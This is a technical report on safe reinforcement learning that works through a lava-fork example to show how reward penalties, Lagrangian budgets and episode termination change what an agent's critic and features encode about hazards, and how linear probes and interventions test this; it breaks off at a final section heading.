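# How the Method Used to Make an Agent Safe Shapes What It Represents About Hazards

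## Agents, hazards and what it means to represent danger

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. An agent that learns by trying things will also try harmful things, and safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit this harm. Engineers can reduce the agent's reward when it causes harm, train it under a limit on total harm, end its run when harm occurs, or block dangerous actions before they take effect.

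Any of these methods can produce an agent that keeps out of lava in a game. But each method changes what the agent experiences and what its network has to predict, so the resulting networks may contain different information about danger. That difference matters when someone removes the safeguard, retrains the agent on another task or puts it somewhere new.

In this report, a hazard is a state or object that can lead to harm, whether or not it does. A violation is an event in which the harm occurs or the agent breaks a safety rule. Lava beside a path is always a hazard, but a violation happens only when the agent steps in it.

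### States, rewards and critics

At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a game board. The agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends in a terminal state, which can be the goal or, in an example from *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), a collision in simulated navigation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0.

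The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting by γ is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which is not a problem when the episode has a fixed, known length.

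A critic is a network that learns to predict a future total. A reward critic predicts the return from a given state, and a cost critic predicts the future harm. Many algorithms train a policy and a reward critic together and use the critic's prediction as a baseline, so that an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than predicted and less likely when worse.

The policy and the critic often share most of their layers. An observation passes through this shared body, which turns it into a list of numbers (the activations), and small output layers called heads convert those numbers into action probabilities, a reward prediction and sometimes a harm prediction. Each head has its own measure of error, its loss L. The gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights of the shared body against a weighted sum of the gradients:

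∇L(policy) + α∇L(reward critic) + β∇L(cost critic)

The designer picks α and β. Training each head shapes the same shared activations. If two states require different outputs from at least one head, their activations must differ, because the head receives no other input. When every head should give the same output for both states, this signal does not train the body to distinguish them, though their activations may still differ because the inputs do.

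Some designs give the policy and the critic separate bodies, which can then represent different things. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and separate bodies in agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. With separate bodies, information about which training level the agent was in rose by 35% in the critic's body and fell by 20% in the policy's. Information that identifies the action taken between two consecutive steps rose by 23% in the policy's body and fell by 48% in the critic's. In such designs, a finding about how the critic represents danger is therefore weak evidence about the policy.

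### The constrained problem and the safeguards

The usual formal statement of safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts harm as the reward counts success. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the harm budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this the standard formulation. The limit applies to an average. A policy can cause harm in some episodes and still satisfy it, unless d is 0 and costs are never negative. The best policy may also have to choose at random between actions, since a mixture can use up the budget exactly where a fixed choice would overshoot it. A stricter rule limits the cost at every single step, and engineers often enforce that kind of rule from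 outside the policy.

A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation. This measures harm and success on one scale, and the designer decides in advance how much success offsets a violation.

The Lagrangian method also penalizes harm, but training adjusts the weight of the penalty, called the multiplier. The multiplier rises while expected harm exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

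Termination ends the episode, or cuts off future reward, when a violation occurs. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty, the agent's only loss from the violation is the future reward it would have collected.

A shield is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes pre-shielding, in which the agent chooses from a list of safe actions, from post-shielding, in which the shield overwrites an unsafe choice.

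### Avoiding a hazard and representing it

Suppose an agent walks around the lava in every test. Several different networks could produce this behaviour. The agent may have learned that turning left earns reward, without responding to the lava at all. A shield may have removed the option of turning the other way. Or the network may represent the lava and steer the agent away because of it.

A separate claim is that the network's activations carry information about the lava, so that someone who saw only the activations could tell whether lava lay ahead. A further claim is that this information drives the avoidance, so that changing it alone would change where the agent walks. A network can contain such information without any later layer using it, or can use it for something other than avoidance, such as cutting a corner as close to the lava as possible.

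Information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the activations, and it is used if changing it changes what the agent does. Philosophers sometimes define representation to require both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that an internal state represents something only if it carries information that the system can exploit, and it treats successful decoding as a simple test of both conditions. Decoding seems too weak a test of whether the system can exploit the information, because it shows only that some readout could, and the agent's own later layers may contain no such readout. For convenience, this report uses "representation" more loosely to mean the pattern of activations that a network computes from its input, together with whatever information the pattern carries.

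### How a linear probe works

The standard tool for finding decodable information is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build one for lava, a researcher runs the finished agent through many episodes, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and labels each moment 1 if lava lies ahead and 0 if it does not. The agent's weights stay frozen. The probe then computes

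p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p is the estimated probability of lava. Fitting means adjusting the weights w and the offset b until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher scores the probe on moments it has not seen, preferably from other levels, since neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly copies of each other.

The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a large, flexible probe can compute the answer itself from information in the activations, and its success then reflects the probe more than the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear readout can recover it, and how complex a decoder must be to recover it. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the hazard in a less direct form.

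Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is often misleading because hazards tend to be rare. If 50 of 1,000 moments have lava ahead, a probe that detects 40 of the 50 and raises a false alarm on 95 of the other 950 is right 89.5% of the time. A rule that always answers "no lava" is right 95% of the time, even though it detects no lava. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. The probe then scores 85% (the mean of 80% and 90%), and the rule scores 50% (the mean of 0% and 100%).

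Both scores depend on the threshold at which p counts as an alarm, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment with lava gets a higher p than a randomly chosen moment without, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the example above, the probe separates the two classes fairly well, yet 95 of its 135 alarms are false.

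Even a high probe score needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed experiments in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang had proposed another check, the control task, which fits the same probe to randomly assigned labels to see how much of its score remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list such controls among the standards for probing work. For a game agent, the most informative comparison is perhaps a probe that reads the raw screen. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the agent's training may have contributed nothing to the score.

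### From decodable to used

Even if a probe beats all these baselines, it doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe found. The probe may have detected something that correlates with lava, such as a colour or a corner of the map. It may also have detected information that the agent encodes but doesn't use. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy kept a linguistic property constant throughout a model's training data, so that knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. Similarly, a probe could detect lava in an agent even if lava was never relevant to the agent's training task.

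Showing use takes an intervention. One kind removes the information. In amnesic probing the researcher deletes from the activations the component that lies along the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and watches whether behaviour changes. Another kind, activation patching, copies that component over from a situation with lava into one without and checks whether the agent starts to act as if lava were there. Neither is airtight. Barez and colleagues point out that deletion can damage other information along the way, and that unchanged behaviour does not prove disuse, since the network may hold a second copy.

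Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied the whole procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step on it and from which side. Fitted on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from other levels, the probes far outperformed probes on the raw board. The researchers then built levels with a short path, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never steps here" to the activations at squares along the short path, and a direction for entering the long path at its first square. The agent switched to the long path in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. It also switched in 28 to 34% of attempts when they used directions from random, unfitted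 probes, so interventions need a baseline too. A claim that an agent uses hazard information has to meet this same standard of proof, although the information tested here was about routes, not danger.

A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on information that the agent itself does not use, as long as that information stays correlated with the hazard in the conditions where the monitor runs.

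### What each kind of evidence can show

We can derive from the training objective what a network has to predict under each safeguard, but not what a particular network learned, because that also depends on its architecture, its experience and luck.

Switching off the safeguard tests whether the policy itself avoids the hazard. An agent that walks into lava once its shield is removed may encode no information about lava, or may encode it but have had no reason to act on it, and behaviour alone cannot show which. Continued training without the hazard measures how long avoidance lasts. Moving the lava or changing its appearance tests whether the agent responds to the lava itself or to the layout it trained on. Only probes and interventions give direct evidence about the inside of the network, and no known study applies them to matched agents trained under all four methods, so the comparison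 must combine derivations, behaviour and scattered measurements of network internals.

### A fork with lava

The derivations use an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands at a fork with two routes to the same goal. The long route returns 7 and has no risk. The short route returns 10 but has a 0.2 chance of stepping in lava. Stepping in lava causes 1 unit of harm but does not by itself stop the agent, which continues to the goal and collects the full 10. There is no discounting.

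| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 7 | 10 |
| Chance of stepping in lava | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.2 |

Without a safeguard, an agent that maximizes its return takes the short route. Its reward critic has to predict 10 on that route whether or not the agent steps in the lava, so the training objective does not depend on the lava.

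## Theory: what reward penalties and Lagrangian training ask the network to predict

A reward penalty and the Lagrangian method both count harm against the agent's reward, so the lava at the fork now affects what the network has to predict.

### The two objectives

With a penalty of p for each violation, the agent maximizes

J(π) − p·C(π),

where J(π) is again the expected return of the policy π and C(π) is its expected total harm. The Lagrangian method starts from a harm budget d and solves

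max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The bracketed term is the amount by which expected harm exceeds the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ pushes the expression down without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within the budget, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the budget. This is a saddle-point problem because the solution is a maximum over policies and a minimum over λ.

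Algorithms look for the saddle point by alternating two steps. They improve the policy at the current multiplier, then measure the harm it causes and update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size.

For the policy step, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived a gradient of the form

E[∇ log π(a|s) · (G − λH)],

where G is the return and H the total harm that follow the action. The budget does not appear, because λd is a constant that no choice of policy can change. If we replace λ with p, we get exactly the gradient for a penalty of that size. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point in practical terms: any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the policy step if it receives r − λc as its reward, where r and c are the reward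 and the harm at one time step.

At a fixed multiplier, reward penalties and Lagrangian training give the policy the same learning signal. If they leave different information in the network, the cause must be another difference between the methods. In Lagrangian training, the multiplier changes during training, and the budget determines where it settles and how much harm the agent continues to experience. Many Lagrangian algorithms also add a cost critic, which a plain penalty does not need.

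### The fork with a penalty

With a penalty of p, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2p and the long route is still worth 7. The agent switches to the long route only when p exceeds 15.

Smaller penalties still change what the reward critic has to predict. At p = 10 the agent always takes the short route and steps in lava in a fifth of its episodes, so its critic has to learn that the route is worth 8 rather than 10. The critic's target therefore depends on the lava even though the agent does nothing to avoid it, and the agent's behaviour alone would not reveal this.

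The threshold of 15 is the extra return from the risky route (3) divided by the extra chance of harm (0.2). Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a general penalty of the same form for tasks in which harm ends the episode. Their formula multiplies the range of possible rewards by the longest expected time to finish, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The penalty must therefore be very large when those choices have little effect on the risk. If the chance of stepping in lava were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the fork would need a penalty above 300. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that larger penalties slowed learning, which is a reason not to set an enormous penalty just to be safe.

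Designers rarely know these quantities in advance. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. When they imposed only the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of penalties produced an agent that met both and did the task well. When they imposed all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Tessler and colleagues found that the right penalty also varies between robots. A fixed penalty of 0.1 kept motor torque below their 25% limit in only four of six simulated robots.

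### The fork with a budget

Suppose the designer sets a budget of 0.05 instead. If the agent takes the short route with probability q, its expected harm is 0.2q, so q can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and has a return of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75.

An agent that maximizes its penalized return will mix the two routes only if they have the same penalized return, which requires 10 − 0.2λ = 7, or λ = 15. This is the saddle point, as the last column of the table shows. That column is the value of the better route plus 0.05λ, and its minimum, at λ = 15, equals the return of the best policy within the budget.

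| Multiplier λ | Short route | Long route | Agent's choice | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | short | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | short | 8.5 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | either | 7.75 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | long | 8 |

In the third row, where λ = 15, every mixture of routes is worth 7 to the agent, so the multiplier does not favour taking the short route a quarter of the time over taking it always or never. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed that this problem is general. Alternating updates produce behaviour that satisfies the constraint on average over a long run, but they need not converge to a single policy that satisfies it.

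In the fork, for example, suppose the agent switches completely to the better route after every update. Each round on the short route raises λ by 0.15η, and each round on the long route lowers it by 0.05η. For λ to stay near 15, the agent must take the long route three times for every time it takes the short one, so it takes the short route a quarter of the time on average over training. But the network saved at the end either always takes the short route, with four times the permitted harm, or always takes the long one. Real policies change more gradually and choose partly at random, so they switch less sharply, but nothing in the policy's objective keeps its share of short-route choices at one quarter.

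Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to feed λ to the policy as an extra input, train it on a range of values, and keep updating λ after training. This would also affect what the policy has to represent. Suppose some forks in training have lava and others don't. At a fork with lava, the policy must take the short route when λ = 10 and the long route when λ = 20. At a fork without lava, it should take the short route in both cases. The policy's activations therefore have to distinguish the two kinds of fork. An ordinary policy, with a fixed λ, has to distinguish them only if its λ is above 15, because below that it takes the short route everywhere.

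### When danger and distance get the same value

With a penalty of 20, the return from the short route is now 6. If the agent sometimes starts from a third place that is perfectly safe but so far from the goal that its return is also 6, the reward critic has to output 6 both there and at the start of the short route. A cost critic has to output 0.2 at the start of the short route and 0 at the distant place.

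Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, use a notation that makes the difference precise. They write a critic's predictions as

V = Φw,

where each row of the matrix Φ holds the network's features (its last shared activations) for one state, and w holds the output weights. For the two places above, the reward critic's targets are (6, 6). A single feature that equals 1 in both places is enough, with a weight of 6. But no multiple of (1, 1) equals the cost critic's targets, (0.2, 0). To predict both reward and harm, the features must tell the two places apart.

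The problem does not require two states to have exactly the same value, which is rare. At a penalty of 20, a 0.2 chance of lava lowers the value as much as losing 4 units of return, and the reward critic only has to predict the total. A network could do this with a single feature for how bad a state is, which mixes danger and distance. A linear probe for lava might then do fairly well in levels where lava is the main reason for low value, but fail in levels where distance is the main reason.

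When the multiplier λ is 10, the critic's target is 8 for the short route and 6 for the distant place. As λ rises to 20, the short route's target falls to 6 while the distant place's stays at 6. A single critic that tracks these changes has to treat the two places differently, at least for a time. Training with a fixed penalty of 20 never requires this. We don't know how much of the distinction survives once λ settles, because the final targets no longer require it.

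The network is also slow to adapt when the multiplier changes. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that a single network trained to predict the value of r − λc must relearn the whole function when λ changes a lot.

### Which Lagrangian agents have a cost critic

Lagrangian methods differ in whether they learn reward and cost separately. Tessler and colleagues train one critic on r − λc and update the multiplier λ from the harm they measure directly, so the argument about danger and distance applies to their design almost as much as to a fixed penalty. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm with one critic for the reward and one for each of K costs. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, also learns reward and cost separately.

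Girstl and colleagues separate the quantities in another way. Their network computes features φ for each state and action, and training requires two weighted sums of these features to match the immediate reward and the immediate harm:

r ≈ φ·w_r and c ≈ φ·w_c.

Another network, M, predicts the discounted total of future features. Multiplying that total by w_r gives the expected future reward Q, and multiplying it by w_c gives the expected future harm K. The agent picks the action with the highest Q − λK, so the multiplier λ affects its choices but not what the networks learn to predict.

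This design in effect builds a linear probe for harm into the training objective. If the training succeeds, a weighted sum can decode harm from φ, and the agent uses that information whenever λ is above 0. Girstl and colleagues tested the design in a small two-dimensional maze, where each step in a marked cell cost 1 and the budget was 5. The agent observed only its own coordinates, so it had to learn from the cost signal where the marked cells were. When the researchers moved the costs, the agent adapted within a few interactions, and it performed the ordinary task about as well as established algorithms. The maze is far simpler than the settings where engineers would want such a method.

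The tie at 6 arises because the reward critic predicts an average. With a penalty of 20, the short route returns 10 in four episodes out of five and −10 in the other, while the distant place always returns 6. A distributional critic predicts the probability of each possible total, so, like a cost critic, it has to separate danger from distance, even if it is trained only on the penalized reward. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains distributional critics for both reward and cost.

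### How a prediction target changes the features

What a network must be able to output at the end of training is only part of the story. Lyle and colleagues also studied how its features change along the way. They considered temporal-difference learning, in which a critic adjusts its prediction for one state towards the reward it just received plus its prediction for the next state. In their simplified model, the features change at the rate

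α × (prediction error) × wᵀ,

where α is the learning rate. A state's features move only if the critic's prediction there is wrong and its output weights are not zero.

When a cost critic shares its body with the policy, this helps at first, because errors in the harm prediction still change the shared features in states where the reward prediction is already correct. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding extra prediction heads, called auxiliary tasks, to a shared representation, and notes that they provide some learning signal even when rewards are sparse. A cost critic on a shared body fits that description, although its purpose is different.

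Harm becomes rare as the agent becomes safe, which is a problem for training a cost critic. Lyle and colleagues showed that when rewards are almost always zero, a critic can predict them well by shrinking its output weights towards zero, and then its features stop changing. In a variant with very many heads whose weights stay fixed, the features shrink towards zero when there is no reward. Their analysis concerns rewards, but the same equations hold for a cost critic if we replace reward with harm.

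In the fork, an agent with a fixed penalty of 20 learns to take the long route. From then on, apart from random exploration, every state it visits has an expected harm of 0, so a critic that always outputs 0 makes no errors and the network gets no new examples of harm from lava. A cost critic that scores actions as well as states can still predict 0.2 for the short route, as long as the algorithm keeps replaying old experience. An agent with a budget of 0.05 keeps stepping in lava, in one episode out of twenty if it settles on the right mixture of routes. Each of those episodes is new evidence about where harm comes from, so the budget may preserve information about the hazard, but only by allowing some harm.

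Temporal-difference learning can also teach a network information that its prediction targets don't require. Lyle and colleagues proved that even in an environment without reward, a table of predictions learned this way comes to contain information about which states tend to follow which. Learning from complete returns does not have this effect. With neural network features, the result holds only under further assumptions. If it carries over to penalized agents, they may well encode where they are on the map. A probe could then find lava by its location, but it would stop working if the lava were moved.

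Lyle and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra targets matter in practice. They gave an Atari-playing agent additional heads that predicted the totals of randomly generated signals. As their theory implied, this agent did well in games with sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in some games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected. The experiments measured game scores, and none of the signals was a hazard, so the results support the mechanism more than the specific prediction about cost critics.

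### Reasons the difference may not appear

There are several reasons to doubt that probes would find a large gap between agents with and without a cost critic.

The most obvious source of information about hazards is the input. Lava usually looks different from plain floor, and even a network with random weights preserves some of that difference through its layers. The network may therefore represent danger and distance separately even if the penalty gives it no reason to.

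The policy may also need to distinguish two states when the reward critic does not. If the agent should turn back at the start of the short route but walk on from the distant place, the policy head has to produce different outputs. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The smallest representation that supports the best policy has two states, one for each action. The smallest one that supports the critic has one state for each possible value, and in this example it does not contain enough information to choose the right action. We therefore learn little from equal values about whether the policy can treat two states alike.

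When the cost critic has its own network, its errors never directly change the policy's features. The harm prediction affects the policy only after the algorithm multiplies it by λ and subtracts it from the reward, which again combines danger and distance into one number.

A separate cost critic could still influence the policy indirectly. Garcin and colleagues found that the policy's body contained 37% more information about future returns when the critic had a separate body than when they shared one. This was because the critic had shifted training towards observations that contained more of this information, not because the policy had become noticeably better at extracting it. A separate cost critic might similarly lead the agent to collect more, or less, experience near hazards, but this is a guess, since Garcin and colleagues tested only reward critics.

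With a shared body, the features the network learns depend on how strongly the designer weights each loss. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may suit value prediction but serve the policy poorly, and when the policy's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate. A cost critic whose loss has a tiny weight could have almost no effect on the shared features.

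Comparing a penalized agent with a typical Lagrangian agent would therefore be a poor test. It would be better to train two agents with the same architecture and multiplier history, one with a cost head and one without. Both could then be probed on pairs of dangerous and distant states that have equal value, so that a probe can't succeed by reading value alone.

### What an average constraint leaves out

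Each episode at the fork contains either 0 or 1 unit of harm, never 0.05, and the budget restricts only how often the 1 occurs. When the possible harm is larger, individual episodes can be much further from the average. For example, a policy that causes no harm in half its episodes and 50 units in the other half meets an average limit of 25.

Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. They trained agents for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, then tested each for 100 episodes. They reported that three standard Lagrangian algorithms met the constraint, yet about half of the episodes were still dangerous. They judged the constraint by the median cost, which was below 25, so no more than half of the episodes can have exceeded the limit, but a share close to half is still high for agents that met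 the constraint.

An ordinary cost critic also predicts only expected harm, so it gives the same output for a guaranteed harm of 0.2 and a one-in-five chance of a harm of 1. Separating harm from reward keeps the two from being confused with each other, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. A distributional cost critic has to produce different outputs for the two cases.

Setting the limit on average cost to zero does not reliably prevent harm, even though an average of zero permits none. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) found that agents trained with two widely used algorithms, one of them Lagrangian, still committed violations in Safety Gym with a limit of zero, even after training had converged. Lowering the limit below zero did not help the Lagrangian agent. It ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward when it was trained with a denser cost, which penalized every step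 that brought it closer to the nearest obstacle.

He and colleagues were interested in behaviour, but the change also gives a cost critic more to learn. A cost of 1 on contact and 0 everywhere else trains a careful agent's critic on almost nothing but zeros. If the cost instead depends on approaching an obstacle, the critic has to predict something about obstacles throughout the episode, even if the agent never touches one. By the argument above, the denser cost should leave richer information about hazards in any features the critic shares with the policy. I know of no experiment that has tested this.

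### A price that lags behind

The multiplier also takes time to respond. If the fork starts at λ = 0 with a step size of η = 1, each round on the short route adds 0.15, so λ takes 100 rounds to reach 15. Throughout those rounds, the agent steps in lava in a fifth of its episodes. If the policy is then slow to change, λ might reach 18 before the agent switches to the long route. There λ falls by only 0.05 per round, so it needs another 60 rounds to return to 15. During those 60 rounds, the agent is more cautious than the budget requires, and its cost critic gets no examples of harm.

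Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, show that the standard multiplier update is what control theory calls an integral controller, a rule that responds to the accumulated sum of past errors. Such controllers tend to react late and overshoot. Earlier researchers had added terms for the current violation and its rate of change, but those versions are sensitive to their settings. The 2026 method also estimates how the changing policy and random noise disturb the measured cost, and corrects the multiplier accordingly. In the best case, it reduced the rate of violations by 74%. Updating the multiplier more often does not by itself prevent overshoot. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that very frequent updates caused significant overshoot when they relied on data from earlier versions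 of the policy.

Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, subtracts an extra term that grows with the square of the distance from the budget. At λ = 15 the fork's objective becomes

7.75 − (ρ/2)(0.2q − 0.05)²,

where ρ sets the strength of the new term. This is highest at q = 0.25 and nowhere else, so the agent finally has a reason to choose the right mixture. In practice the benefit depends on tuning. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning the same ρ often controls both the correction to the policy and the growth of the multiplier, which can make the multiplier grow aggressively and oscillate.

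In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the squared term with a different multiplier for every state. They argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. Their neural network takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier, which sets how heavily to penalize harm there. If trained well, the network in effect maps the hazards, and they report that its outputs reliably identify local risks.

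A multiplier network can also lose what it has learned. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that when the policy improves and stops visiting a dangerous region, further training can erase the high multiplier there, even though the region is as dangerous as before. They designed their training procedure partly to prevent this. Even if the network learns an accurate map of hazards, the agent may not contain that map, because the network only sets penalties during training and the policy acts without it.

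## Theory: what ending the episode teaches about danger

Termination involves neither a fine nor a budget, and the agent loses only the reward it would have gone on to collect. A critic trained by temporal-difference learning registers this loss through its target for each time step,

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the critic's prediction for the next state, and d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. When d = 1 the second term disappears, so the violation costs the agent γV(s′), an amount that the designer never sets directly.

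*Recovery RL* (2020) treats ending the episode as a move into a terminal state that gives no reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that for an agent maximizing expected reward, the end of all experience (death) has the same value as such a state. Their idealized agent behaves as if death gave a reward of 0, although it doesn't store that value anywhere. They concluded that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Failing to find a "death" variable inside a network would therefore be weak evidence that the network cannot avoid fatal hazards.

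### The fork under termination

In the fork example, the agent receives its reward of 10 at the goal, so it gets nothing if the episode ends in the lava. The short route is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is still more than the 7 for the long route. The agent therefore keeps taking the short route, and a fifth of its episodes end in lava. Ending the episode here is equivalent to a penalty of 10, but the penalty must be above 15 to make the long route the better choice.

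Termination would deter the agent if it were more likely to step in the lava. If that probability is q, the short route is worth 10(1 − q), which falls below 7 once q exceeds 0.3. In general, termination deters the agent when the probability of stepping in the lava, multiplied by the reward it would forgo, exceeds the advantage of the risky route.

The designer can also attach a reward r_e to termination. The short route is then worth 8 + 0.2r_e, so the agent switches when r_e is below −5. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, for deterministic environments with episodes of fixed length. If r_e is low enough, the best policy under termination is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. They consider this condition easy to meet in practice. But finding the threshold of −5 still takes the same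 knowledge of returns and risks as finding the penalty of 15.

A bonus for surviving also works. If reaching the goal adds an extra η to the reward on both routes, the short route is worth 8 + 0.8η and the long route 7 + η, so the agent switches to the long route when η exceeds 5. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a Lagrangian method. Adding a constant to every reward adds a term proportional to the probability of survival, and the constant acts as the multiplier in a problem that requires a minimum chance of surviving.

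| Version of the fork | Short route | Long route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava does not end the episode | 10 | 7 | short |
| Lava ends the episode | 8 | 7 | short |
| Lava ends the episode with a reward of −6 | 6.8 | 7 | long |
| Lava ends the episode, and the goal pays 6 more | 12.8 | 13 | long |

The implied penalty also varies from place to place. Suppose a second fork has the same lava and the same 0.2 risk, but the routes return 30 and 27. The short route again gains 3, but termination lowers its value to 24, so this time the agent takes the long route. A fixed penalty of 10 would leave the short route ahead at both forks. Under termination, an agent can therefore become careless near the end of an episode, when it has little reward left to lose. The implied penalty also depends on the discount factor. For an agent that earns 1 per step indefinitely, the future is worth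 about 100 when γ = 0.99 and about 10 when γ = 0.9, so a change that designers usually make for other reasons can alter the implied penalty tenfold.

### When termination attracts the agent

If the future return is negative, an agent gains by ending the episode. Suppose the long route returns −5 and the short route −2, with all the negative rewards coming after the point where the lava lies. Without termination, the agent ranks the routes as before. With termination, stepping into the lava returns 0, so an agent that can do so on purpose will.

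Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks death when all rewards are negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses the agent's behaviour, even though the same shift makes no difference to an agent whose experience never ends.

Something similar happens in practice. Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy demonstrations by rewarding it according to a second network's score of how closely its behaviour matches them. Depending on the formula, the reward is always positive, always negative, or neutral, meaning it can take either sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared these versions in small grid worlds. Agents with positive rewards never learned the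 task and stayed until the time limit in every environment. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. A designer who adds a survival bonus so that the agent avoids termination therefore risks training an agent that survives without completing its task.

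### What the critic's targets contain

Even when termination doesn't deter the agent, it changes what the reward critic has to predict. With termination, the target on the short route is 8 before the lava and 10 once the agent has passed it safely. Without termination, the target is 10 in both places, so termination gives the network a training signal for distinguishing them. This may help explain why an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where dying only ends the episode, develops features that respond to hazards.

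The critic can still confuse danger with distance, as it can under a penalty, because a safe place with a return of 8 has the same target as the start of the short route. The size of the signal also depends on how much reward is at stake. The lava lowers the target by 2 at the first fork and by 6 at the second, although the danger is the same. A probe that relies on this drop might work well in levels with large rewards and miss the same lava in levels with small ones.

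Adding a cost critic separates the two quantities, and termination makes the critic's output easy to interpret. If each violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total cost is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a violation. *Recovery RL* trains a risk critic on this principle. With no discounting, the critic should output 0.2 at the start of the short route at either fork. This output cannot be ambiguous between a certain small harm and an unlikely large one, because the cost function assigns every violation the same cost. *Recovery RL* also trains the critic on recorded examples of violations, so it does not depend entirely on those the agent encounters.

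### No data from after the violation

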